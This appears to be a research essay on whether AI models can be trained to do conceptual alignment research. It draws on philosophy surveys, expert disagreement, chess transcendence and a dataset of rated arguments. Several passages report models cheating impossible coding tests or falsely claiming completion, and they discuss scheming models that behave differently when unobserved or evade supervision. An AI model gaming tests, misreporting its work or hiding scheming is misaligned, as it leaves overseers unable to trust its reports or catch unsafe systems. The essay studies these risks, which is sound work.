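PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists more than 2 million books and articles. Many are behind paywalls, and some are reviews or belong to neighbouring subjects. If only a tenth were available for training, at 10,000 tokens each, they would contain 2 billion tokens, which is 20 times the top of the narrow alignment estimate and about the same as the low estimate for machine-learning papers. This total leaves out encyclopedias, lecture notes and web discussion.

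Philosophers do not agree on what this literature has established. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. On free will, 59 percent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that free will is possible even if earlier events determine every choice. Another 19 percent thought that people have free will of a kind that determinism would rule out, and 11 percent thought there is no free will.

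Philosophers were split more evenly on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes after a reliable predictor has guessed the choice, with 31 percent for taking one box and 39 percent for taking both. Alignment researchers who work on decision theory argue about the same puzzle. Philosophers broadly agreed on some questions, and about 80 percent accepted that an external world exists and that people can know about it.

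The survey measures disagreement about conclusions, not about the quality of arguments. Two philosophers can disagree about free will and still agree that a paper contains a bad inference. If such agreement is common, a developer could train a model on philosophers' judgements of arguments without first settling the questions that divide them. The same might hold for alignment researchers who disagree about how likely deception is.

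*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested models on a standard method in philosophy, in which one person proposes a definition, another finds a case it gets wrong, and the first revises the definition. If a chair is defined as "furniture for sitting on", a sofa is a counterexample. Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model produce counterexamples and another revise the definition, over thousands of cycles covering 20 concepts.

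The definitions grew longer with each round of repair but did not become more accurate. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid. A model acting as the judge also rejected many, but accepted about twice as many as the experts did. The experts' verdicts on individual counterexamples were moderately consistent with each other and with the model's, so the judgements were not arbitrary. But training against the model's verdicts would reward many counterexamples that experts reject.

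As in AlphaProof, a model produces attempts and something else judges them. Unlike AlphaProof, the definitions did not improve with repetition, but Drucker and Mahowald did not train their models on the successful counterexamples, which weakens the contrast. Nobody can tell from this experiment whether training on the experts' judgements would have helped.

There is little other evidence about models and philosophy. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of research on language models, describes studies in which non-specialists found passages by GPT-3 comparable to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, though professionals could detect differences. GPT-3 is now very old, and imitating a well-known author is easier than finding a new argument. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) found that newer and larger models are better at judging philosophical arguments.

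The *AI Philosophy Competition* is a more direct test. It asked for essays written mainly by AI, with a report on how the entrant produced each one, and closed to entries on 31 October 2026. A committee of philosophers that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge the essays, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January. *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, notes that the judges lean towards fairly technical areas, where models might be expected to do better, so a good result would be weaker evidence about the rest of philosophy. It would also show what a person can get from a model by choosing the best of many attempts, which is easier than getting good work every time.

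Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that publication in a leading journal is useful evidence because several demanding experts have judged the article worthwhile. Philosophers have no quick substitute for this kind of reading, and a committee can read only a few dozen essays. In mathematics, Lean's kernel can accept millions of valid proofs a day, regardless of who wrote them.

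### Volume against checkability

The table places each field by how much text it has and how people can judge its results.

| | A computer or an experiment can check results | People must judge results by argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Much text** | Code; mathematics | Philosophy |
| **Little text** | Formal proof in Lean; empirical alignment research, in part | Conceptual alignment research |

The fields in the left-hand column suggest that volume matters less when a checker is available. The training set of The Stack v3 is at least 80,000 times as large as Mathlib, yet models are now very good at both ordinary programming and Lean. Philosophy, in the top row, has plenty of text from which a model can learn its main positions and arguments, but models have produced nothing there comparable to their results in mathematics. On this evidence, a lack of reliable feedback is a bigger obstacle for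 conceptual alignment research than a lack of text. With twenty times as much alignment writing, the field would have roughly as much text as philosophy but still no checker.

However, four cells with one or two fields in each can't establish this. The fields differ in many other ways, including how much developers care about them. AI companies have spent heavily on training models to program and prove theorems, partly because programming is valuable and progress in both is easy to measure. They have had less reason to train models to write original philosophy, so some of the gap may come from lack of effort.

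Successes are also harder to recognise in fields where results are hard to check. Lean's developers could confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day. If a model wrote an equally important argument about free will, philosophers might take years to recognise it, and some never would. Models could therefore be better at philosophy and conceptual alignment research than the available evidence suggests.

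Related text also makes the rows harder to compare. Empirical alignment research can draw on machine-learning code, much as AlphaProof drew on ordinary code and mathematics. Conceptual alignment research can draw on philosophy, economics and computer science, but nobody has shown how much skill in those fields carries over.

Empirical alignment research also fits its cell less neatly than Lean does. In Yin and Gao's work, applying a tactic took an average of 0.12 seconds. An alignment experiment may require training a model for hours or days, and a researcher must then decide whether the result means what it seems to. Developers could build a training loop around parts of this work, such as improving a monitor's score on a fixed test, but they could run far fewer attempts than AlphaProof did. They would also need many well-posed problems, of which AlphaProof had 80 million.

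## Arguments about learning from a disputed literature

The comparison between fields suggests that conceptual alignment research lacks reliable feedback more than it lacks text. An argument about how models learn leads to a similar conclusion. It combines points from Carlsmith and from Bowkis and colleagues:

1. A model gains judgement about a kind of research from examples of good work or from feedback on its own attempts.
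2. Someone has to choose the examples or give the feedback, and that person must be able to tell good work from bad.
3. In conceptual alignment research, experts disagree about which work is good.
4. Developers therefore have no dependable way to teach a model good judgement in conceptual alignment research.

If the argument is sound, a literature a hundred times larger would not solve the problem, because the extra essays would disagree as well.

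### How much alignment researchers disagree

Carlsmith groups conceptual alignment research with philosophy, futurism and some political debate. He believes these fields have made some progress but have far more lasting disagreement than the experimental sciences. Several surveys give a rough idea of how far this applies to AI safety.

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, almost all of whom they found through LessWrong. The respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least about theory. They generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment or covered the plausible approaches well.

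They also predicted their colleagues' ratings of research directions accurately. They were much worse at predicting colleagues' views on other subjects, such as how soon AI would match people across most tasks, so their accuracy was not just a general talent for guessing what others think. Alignment researchers seem to agree on which directions the field considers promising, though a researcher can know the average opinion and still disagree with it.

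O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical safety and security research on how much each could reduce severe harm and how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Practical evaluation and monitoring scored higher than theoretical work, and 52 of the 53 named at least one area that scored well on both questions.

These ratings are weak evidence of agreement, because each area received only about five assessments, and the top-ranked area had three ratings for importance and four for tractability. Respondents also chose the categories that matched their own expertise. People who think a line of research is worthless probably did not rate it, so a high score may mean only that the people working on a subject believe in it.

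Disagreement is easier to see on specific claims. In 2026, CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. In an open online poll, 84 percent agreed. A panel of 14 researchers was split, with an average of 0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. The standard deviation was 2.6, not far from the 3.2 or so that answers spread evenly over the scale would give. About half the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, so it was a poor sample of alignment researchers. Some members said the answer depended on details the question left out, such as how hard developers train against the tools.

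Some disagreement comes from unfamiliarity. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. A developer could leave out people unfamiliar with these concepts when choosing judges, though this would not settle disputes among those who know the literature well. Clusters also matter because people in the same cluster may make the same mistakes.

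None of these surveys had two researchers independently grade the same set of conceptual papers, which would be the most direct test. Suppose two experts did this for 100 papers, each of which was either sound or unsound, and gave opposite verdicts on 40. For each of those 40, one expert must be wrong, so their average error rate would be at least 20 percent. It could be higher, because they could both be wrong about some of the 60 papers they agreed on.

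### What a model learns from conflicting texts

A model that trains on opposing essays learns who says what. If k authors write equally often in a given context x, the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of their own probabilities:

f(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

Here fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that author i would write y next. If seven out of ten authors answer "yes" to a question and three "no", an ideal model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent. When the context contains clues to the author, such as a name, a forum or a favourite term, the model gives more weight to the authors who fit them. It can predict both sides of a dispute very well this way, but the formula does not depend on which side is right.

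True statements might still have an advantage if they follow a pattern and errors do not. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on mathematics problems that appeared twice in the training data, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent, measured against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced.

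This small advantage disappeared when the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem. The 86-million-parameter model then favoured the correct solution in 49 percent of comparisons, and models with between 418 million and 3 billion parameters did so in 49 to 51 percent. When solutions that followed the false rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the model favoured the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons. In one exception, the false rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, and the model gave the correct solution a higher probability. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

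A mistaken school of thought in alignment would resemble the consistent false rule more than the random slips, because its members share assumptions about how AI systems will behave, and a reader who knows those assumptions can often predict their conclusions. But Krestnikov's models were small and learned from artificial data that contained little evidence, apart from the solutions, of which rule was right. A large model also trains on text about experiments, other sciences and criticism of each school, and some of that text could provide evidence against a false assumption. The experiment shows that learning to predict text does not automatically lead a model to the truth, but a model with more evidence might still work out which side is right.

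### How a model can outperform the people it imitates

A model that imitates fallible people can sometimes outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the written moves of online chess games, using only games by players below a chosen rating and never showing the models the ratings. One model learned from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300, yet both played at a level of about 1500.

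They did this only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable output almost every time. Weak players make different blunders, so a good move can still be the most common choice in a position. Choosing the most probable move works like a vote among the players. At the normal temperature, the model sometimes plays the blunders too. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that samples from the average of its teachers' choices can't do better than its best teacher, because its expected score is the average of the teachers' scores.

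A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Its training games had less variety, at least in the common positions that the researchers could compare. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a player rated 1500 from one rated 2000. They also stress that the vote removes errors, and that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

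The vote helps most when the errors are independent. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that nine experts each have a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of each other. The probability that at least five of them are right is:

126 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4⁴ + 84 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4³ + 36 × 0.6⁷ × 0.4² + 9 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4 + 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.73

If the nine instead belong to three equal schools whose members always agree, there are only three independent opinions. The probability that at least two schools are right is:

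3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ ≈ 0.65

| Voters | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 independent experts | 60% | 73% |
| 99 independent experts | 60% | 98% |
| 3 equal schools, with any number of members | 60% | 65% |
| 9 independent experts | 40% | 27% |
| 99 independent experts | 40% | 2% |

Adding independent experts helps a great deal if each is right more often than not, but it makes the result worse if the question is so misleading that each is usually wrong. Adding members to the same schools makes no difference as long as the schools remain equal in size. If one school has most of the members, that school decides the vote, and the chance of being right falls back to 60 percent.

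Prolific writers also get more votes in training data, and a few people wrote much of the alignment theory in the 2022 collection. Conceptual essays are harder to count as votes than chess moves are, because thousands of players reach the same opening position, while few essays address exactly the same question in the same terms.

Voting works better when mistakes are spread over many different wrong answers. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20 percent of the facts and had independent mistaken beliefs about the rest. The model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly because the experts' mistakes were scattered. The same effect should help with obscure factual questions about the alignment literature. It probably helps less with the main disputes, such as whether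 training is likely to produce a deceptive model, where a few well-known answers each have many supporters.

### Choosing between experts and combining them

Abreu and colleagues accept that people often share misconceptions, and describe two ways for a model to surpass its sources without taking a majority vote. One is to give more weight to people who know the subject. This works if experts write more about the questions they understand, as lawyers do about law. In their experiments, models trained on data from enough such specialists became highly accurate even when each specialist knew only a small part of the material.

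Alignment researchers also specialise, so a model can reasonably learn interpretability from people who do interpretability. But in a conceptual dispute, how much a person writes may reflect conviction more than knowledge. People who think agent foundations is a mistake have little reason to write hundreds of posts about it, so most of the text on it comes from people who believe in it.

The other way is to combine what different people know. If one expert knows that Ana's employer is a certain bank and another knows which city the bank is in, a model can learn where Ana's employer is based even though neither expert knew. A model could similarly connect separate alignment essays and produce a criticism that nobody has published. This seems the most promising way for a model to learn something new from alignment essays. But Abreu and colleagues gave the experts no false beliefs in this part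 of their research. In a disputed literature, a model could combine two mistaken claims just as easily as two correct ones.

### Feedback from people who make the same mistakes

Developers can also reward work that experts approve instead of relying on imitation. But if they hire judges from a single school of thought to avoid disagreement, the model will learn that school's mistakes along with its insights.

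When judges disagree, developers at least know that some of them are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about mistakes that all the judges make. They call a task hard to supervise if it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph also has no clear criteria, but people do it reliably, so a model can learn it from their answers. A whole field can agree on an error, as physicists did about the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. They widely accepted it in the nineteenth century, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up.

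More approved examples do not correct an error of this kind. Suppose 50 research drafts contain an obvious flaw that reviewers catch 90 percent of the time, and another 50 contain a subtle flaw that they catch 10 percent of the time. The reviewers will approve 5 drafts with the obvious flaw and 45 with the subtle one. A model trained on the approved drafts will learn to avoid the obvious flaw, but training will repeatedly reward the subtle one. Ten times as many drafts would give the same proportions.

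People trained by the same reviewers would have this problem too. Bowkis and colleagues think it will be worse for models, partly because training puts more pressure on a model to win approval than a human researcher normally faces. Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, a model might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal), and the model being tested could then work out what the researchers are looking for. Carlsmith adds that readers usually have good reason to believe a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, but may have less reason to believe this of a model.

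Models' errors may also be more correlated than people's. Copies of one model have the same weights, and different models often learn from similar data in similar ways. A thousand copies that all approve an argument could therefore be closer to one school of thought than to a thousand independent experts.

Correlation can also make a collection of correct studies misleading. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but that may all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose that the chance of scheming starts at 50 percent and that each paper halves the odds. If the papers were independent, they would bring the chance down to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore show nothing, the chance of scheming is:

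0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

That is 5 percent, about fifty times higher. Someone has to notice the common assumption and estimate how likely it is to be false, which is itself a conceptual judgement.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. This is a good reason to demand high reliability from automated research before trusting it with decisions about release. The argument matters less for everyday work, where a bad threat model or a weak objection wastes time but people can still correct it.

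Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss errors in alignment research. Their examples from current models come mostly from tasks with clearer answers. For instance, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of attempts. These cases show that models can present failed work as success, but researchers caught these failures.

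### Whether general reasoning transfers

The argument assumes that a model must learn judgement about alignment from alignment researchers. It might instead learn to reason in fields with better feedback and then apply that skill to alignment. Noticing that a conclusion does not follow, or that a definition has changed halfway through an essay, is useful in mathematics, law and alignment. In 2025, Carlsmith found leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and useful for thinking through conceptual questions. That is one philosopher's impression, but it would be surprising if models could learn good conceptual reasoning only with an automatic checker for it.

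Bowkis and colleagues are sceptical. They point out that the unstructured tasks models do well, such as ordinary writing, tend to be ones that people can judge reliably, so success on them does not show that a model will do well where people's judgement is poor. A developer can train a model on a related task with clear answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it gets better at designing new tests. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the model may learn only to predict the results of bad tests.

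Carlsmith suggests checking transfer in stages. A developer could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that experts can still judge, and use the result to estimate how it will do on even harder problems. This would be real evidence, but the last step would still be an extrapolation, and a scheming model could behave differently once nobody could check its work. Carlsmith also worries that if good conceptual judgement emerges only after a lot of training in other fields, the first models to have it may already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

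### Agreeing about arguments

Experts who disagree about a conclusion may still agree about the quality of an argument. Carlsmith says that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, a new argument or a forceful objection, and researchers have begun to collect judgements of this kind. The goal would be to match the best human researchers, which does not require anyone to know the answers in advance.

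This reply considerably weakens the claim about disagreement, but Carlsmith thinks the remaining disagreement about quality is still a reason for pessimism.

Good arguments also exist on both sides of many disputes. A model trained to produce them might become excellent at finding the weakest step in anyone's reasoning without becoming reliable at judging which side is right. That skill would be very useful for much conceptual work, but a developer deciding whether a system is safe to release also needs the right conclusion.

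### Starting with empirical research

Carlsmith's main answer is to automate empirical alignment research first, since experiments provide better feedback, and then use that research to find better ways of judging conceptual work. Researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether an AI system helps those readers catch them. They could also keep recent results in a specialised field out of a model's training data, and see whether physicists from outside that field can use the model to reproduce them. In both cases the researchers know the right answer, so they can measure which methods of supervision work.

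Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, using tasks that specialists can judge and other people can't. They have doubts about the common method of breaking a hard judgement into easier parts, because some of the parts will still be matters of opinion and existing methods don't handle correlated evidence well when combining the parts. But they agree that the method is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

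This plan needs less agreement among alignment theorists than the original argument suggests, because its correct answers come from planted errors and from other fields. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a model as good at alignment research as the best people will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. But he accepts that deciding whether to trust such a model is partly a conceptual task, since someone must combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The experiments could show that a method catches planted errors or reproduces known results, but they could not show directly that it catches errors no expert has yet recognised.

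### Which premises survive

The first premise is too strong if it requires the examples and feedback to come from alignment research itself. Models can apply reasoning skills from other fields and combine ideas that no single author has put together. Nobody has yet shown how much these abilities help in conceptual alignment work, but they are enough to make the argument inconclusive.

The argument that someone must be able to recognise good work is stronger, although that person does not have to judge every example. Voting can remove scattered mistakes, but it offers little protection against mistakes shared by a whole school of thought. Developers can plant errors to test a method of supervision without settling any dispute, but they eventually have to decide whether a model's judgement is good enough to rely on.

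The evidence that researchers disagree is too weak to support the argument that relies on it. The surveys show that researchers differ in their predictions and priorities but rank research directions in roughly the same order. They do not measure how often competent researchers disagree about whether a given argument is sound. If they usually agree, developers could teach a model a good deal from a small and disputed literature. Errors that researchers share would still be a problem, and they are a stronger reason than disagreement to distrust a model's conclusions about whether a system is safe.

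## Curated datasets for alignment research

Most of the data gathered for alignment research is finished writing, because it already exists and is easy to collect. Records of researchers at work and expert verdicts on particular arguments take far more effort to produce. So far, the evidence of usefulness is strongest for the verdicts, since a few hundred of them were enough to make one model a much better judge of arguments.

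### Finished writing

The Alignment Research Dataset, which has about 14,000 documents, supplies the text for a chatbot. In early 2023 the LessWrong user ArthurB offered $5,000 for a conversational agent that could talk newcomers through common misconceptions about alignment. Stampy's *Alignment Chatbot* (2023), a set of project slides from the volunteers who maintain the dataset, describes how their chatbot retrieves the passages closest in meaning to a user's question and uses a language model to write an answer from them.

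*Introducing AlignmentSearch*, by Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee, announced a similar agent prompted by the same bounty. The agent later moved to Stampy's site. The launch notice for AISafety.info's *AI Safety Chatbot* warned that the prototype might give inaccurate answers even though it cited established sources.

These chatbots retrieve passages from the dataset, such as someone's past reply to an objection, but the model that writes the answer is no better at alignment research than it was before. One plan in the discussion of the bounty *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo* was to fine-tune a language model on the alignment literature, starting with a weak model as a trial, and then add retrieval. It is unclear whether anyone carried this out, or has since trained a research assistant on the dataset and measured the result. A useful test would be to train two copies of a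 model, one with the dataset and one with the same amount of other text, and have experts grade their research without knowing which copy produced it.

The collection can also serve as a set of labelled examples. Kirchner and colleagues used the papers in the 2022 version to train their classifier for alignment papers. A developer could train a similar classifier on the newer version to find alignment text in a web crawl, then repeat that text in the training data or leave it out.

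The maintainers' warning that LessWrong posts overemphasise doom matters more for training than for the chatbot, which retrieves only passages relevant to a question. A model trained on the whole collection would learn that emphasis too, though Tice and colleagues' results with stories of badly behaved AI suggest that the harm might be small. Users of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* can load one source at a time, so a developer could easily leave out LessWrong, but would lose some of the conceptual writing that is hardest to find elsewhere.

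Some entries in the dataset also record votes, comment counts and karma, a forum's score for a post. These judgements of quality are easy to collect, and Cotton-Barratt recommends looking for ways to extract more signal from existing conceptual research. But readers can vote for a post because of a famous author or a welcome conclusion as easily as for a sound argument, and a vote doesn't show which step of the argument they liked.

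### Records of research in progress

The 2023 forum post that proposed recording alignment researchers at work described edit histories as among the most promising sources. Google Docs already saves them, so researchers could contribute documents they had finished years before. Someone could also write a bot to log the history of any document shared with it. The record would include reviewers' comments, so a model could practise revising a draft in response to criticism. The author thought code was less important, because models could already learn to program from other people's code.

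Screen recordings and keystrokes would capture more of the work, including what a researcher reads and which experiments fail. As a precedent, the post cited an OpenAI model that learned to play Minecraft from YouTube videos. Meetings would add the questions researchers ask each other and their attempts to explain half-formed ideas.

The most informative recordings would probably include spoken commentary. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, filmed himself training a small language model without the usual information about word order, to see whether it could learn the order anyway. He made the video for human learners, and estimated that narrating ordinary work would make it take 10 to 20 percent longer.

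At 100 words a minute, an hour of such commentary contains 6,000 words, or about 8,000 tokens. If 100 researchers each recorded 100 hours, they would produce about 80 million tokens, close to the top of the narrow estimate for all published alignment research. Narrating would add between 900 and 1,700 hours to their combined work. Much of the talk would be dull, but it would include the abandoned ideas that papers leave out.

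The privacy objections include the risk of leaks as well as the discomfort of being watched. A central archive would be an attractive target for hackers, and a model trained on it could leak its contents. The post gives the example of a public research assistant that someone could prompt to explain a company's secret work, or to simulate dozens of conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky to find the best way to persuade him. It also warns that researchers could come to be expected to record themselves, and that a reputation for constant surveillance would put off newcomers to the field. It suggests making participation voluntary, strictly limiting access, and letting researchers store their own recordings and decide when to release them. These safeguards would reduce the risk from the archive, but they wouldn't stop a model from revealing what it had already learned.

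The author preferred this approach partly because a model that imitates people seemed less likely to cheat than one that seeks a reward. Human feedback would come only at the end, to improve a model that could already do most of the work. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning instead.

The post suggested that one organisation could run the collection and invited interested researchers to get in touch. It is unclear whether such an organisation ever formed, or whether any AI company records its own alignment researchers for training. People who direct a model through an experiment leave a written record of their instructions and corrections, which may be a version of the same data that is cheaper to collect.

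In other fields, companies already buy something similar to these recordings. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on how models learn, describes an industry with billions of dollars in annual revenue. For each skill, such as polishing Word documents or drafting securities filings, at least hundreds of experts write example answers, draft marking schemes and explain their reasoning. It would be hard to find hundreds of experts for each skill in alignment research.

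### Expert ratings of arguments

Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and three colleagues have tried to collect judgements that experts can agree on even when they disagree about conclusions. Each entry in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* has a position, a critique of it, and at least one expert's rating of the critique, which the expert can give without deciding whether the position is true.

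Suppose someone defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences for wellbeing. A critic could object that people's moral intuitions also depend on how the consequences come about, or that the theory breaks down when the amount of wellbeing is infinite. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the second objection is nearly irrelevant if the defender was explicitly discussing only finite cases.

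The first version has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Of the positions, 168 come from books and another 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find difficult critiques, the team had models write many, had the best model judges rate them all, and picked from those the judges disagreed on. The team also kept some that the judges rated highly, whether or not they deserved it.

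Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- Centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the share of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down what it means.
- Dead weight is the share that contributes nothing to the argument.
- Single issue is how far it keeps to one objection.
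- The overall rating starts from centrality times strength and takes the rest into account.

The product of a critique's centrality and strength is roughly the fraction by which the critique lowers the chance that a position's conclusion is true. Suppose a position says that Z follows from either X or Y, and that X and Y are independent and each 50 percent likely. The chance of Z is then 75 percent. Refuting X completely would lower it to 50 percent, a drop of one third, so a critique of X alone has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. A direct calculation gives the same result, since the chance of Z falls from 75 to 62.5 percent, a drop of one sixth.

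Other rules define a good objection. An appeal to authority adds no strength. Bad arguments lower a critique's correctness score but don't reduce the strength of a sound argument made alongside them. If the position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. A critique that finds an obvious loophole in a proposed alignment technique scores highly even if the loophole is easy to close. This rule suits safety work, where people want to hear about a flaw before deciding how hard it is to fix.

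### An argument about Aunt Dahlia

One entry concerns the "is–ought gap", the idea that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what people ought to do. It gives an argument that is supposed to bridge the gap: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* objects that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique objects to the premise that all her beliefs are true. For the argument to work, that premise must imply that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave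 this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique a score of 0.9. It correctly noted that the premise describes a belief, but concluded that the belief's content still introduced a moral claim. The team describes this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. Showing the model rated examples beforehand led it to reason more carefully and avoid some of these errors.

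### How many expert hours it took

The 951 critiques received 1,458 ratings, of which Cooper made 946 and Oesterheld 211. Four other people made the remaining 301. Rating a short critique of a short position took about 5 to 15 minutes, so the total time was roughly:

1,458 × 5 minutes ≈ 120 hours, up to 1,458 × 15 minutes ≈ 360 hours

Four to six people also spent 7 to 8 hours each in meetings about their disagreements, which adds 28 to 48 hours of expert time. This brings the total to about 150 to 410 hours, or four to ten weeks of full-time work for one person. The true figure is probably higher, because some ratings took more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the announcement of an early release. The estimate also leaves out the time spent writing and choosing the critiques, developing the rubric, and revising ratings.

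Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. An AI company could easily pay for ten times as many ratings, but it might struggle to find enough people whose judgement it trusts. Cooper alone would have spent around 80 to 240 hours on the first version, and most of the dataset reflects Cooper's standards. Only a small minority of entries in the early release were about AI safety or decision theory, the subjects the team cares about most. Far fewer expert hours therefore went into alignment arguments than into the dataset as a whole.

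### Whether the experts agree

These ratings are the closest thing to a test of whether two experts would reach the same verdict on the same piece of reasoning, which the surveys of alignment researchers could not show. However, most of the critiques are far shorter than a paper, and many have nothing to do with alignment.

The team measures disagreement between two raters with a weighted average of the differences between their scores:

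0.5 × |overall| + 0.2 × |centrality × strength| + 0.1 × |correctness| + 0.1 × |clarity| + 0.05 × |dead weight| + 0.05 × |single issue|

Each pair of bars means the absolute difference on that item. For very unclear critiques, only clarity and the overall rating count. On the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on centrality times strength, and 1 on correctness, which gives 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73.

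The experts disagreed noticeably with one another, but less than GPT-5, a strong 2025 model, disagreed with Cooper. Cooper and Oesterheld both rated 209 critiques, and their ratings differed by 0.139 on average. Two other raters differed from Cooper by 0.151 and 0.159. GPT-5, the best model in the original tests, differed from Cooper by an average of 0.208, about 50% more than Oesterheld did.

For a more careful check, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated part of the set. They then discussed their differences, but were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed. The raters' first scores differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final scores differed from it by 0.058 to 0.069. Only three large disagreements remained. Most of the others had come from reading the position or the critique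 differently, or from different views about how much detail a refutation needs.

One of the three that survived shows a limit of the method. The position is that poverty does not reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it. The critique is that it would be strange to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The critique depends on an intuition, and a rater who doesn't share it has no step in the argument to check.

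Raters with opposite views on another critique's conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This supports Carlsmith's hope that people can recognise good arguments on both sides of a dispute. But there were only six raters, and four of them co-wrote the paper, so the result can't show whether they share mistakes that other experts would notice. The authors accept that different raters might have produced different results.

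### How well models judge arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* compares models by checking whether they rank pairs of critiques of the same position in the same order as Cooper did. The penalty for a wrong order is the difference between Cooper's two scores, and the penalty for a tie is half that. Reversing critiques that Cooper rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of only 0.02, but ranking the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument above the good one would add a full point. A model can overrate every critique and still do well if it gets the order right.

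| Judge | Average ranking error, 856 pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Newer and larger models generally did better. This was not guaranteed, since a company could have trained its latest model to please users or defer to accepted opinions, and either would make it a worse critic. But style may explain part of the scores. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the team's long ones are almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising who wrote each critique.

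Extended reasoning before answering made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Most of the differences were small compared with the margin of error. The team's best guess is that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and code and it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. That would be evidence against the hope that skill in fields where answers can be checked will transfer to alignment. But the team prompted every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning did some reasoning in their answers.

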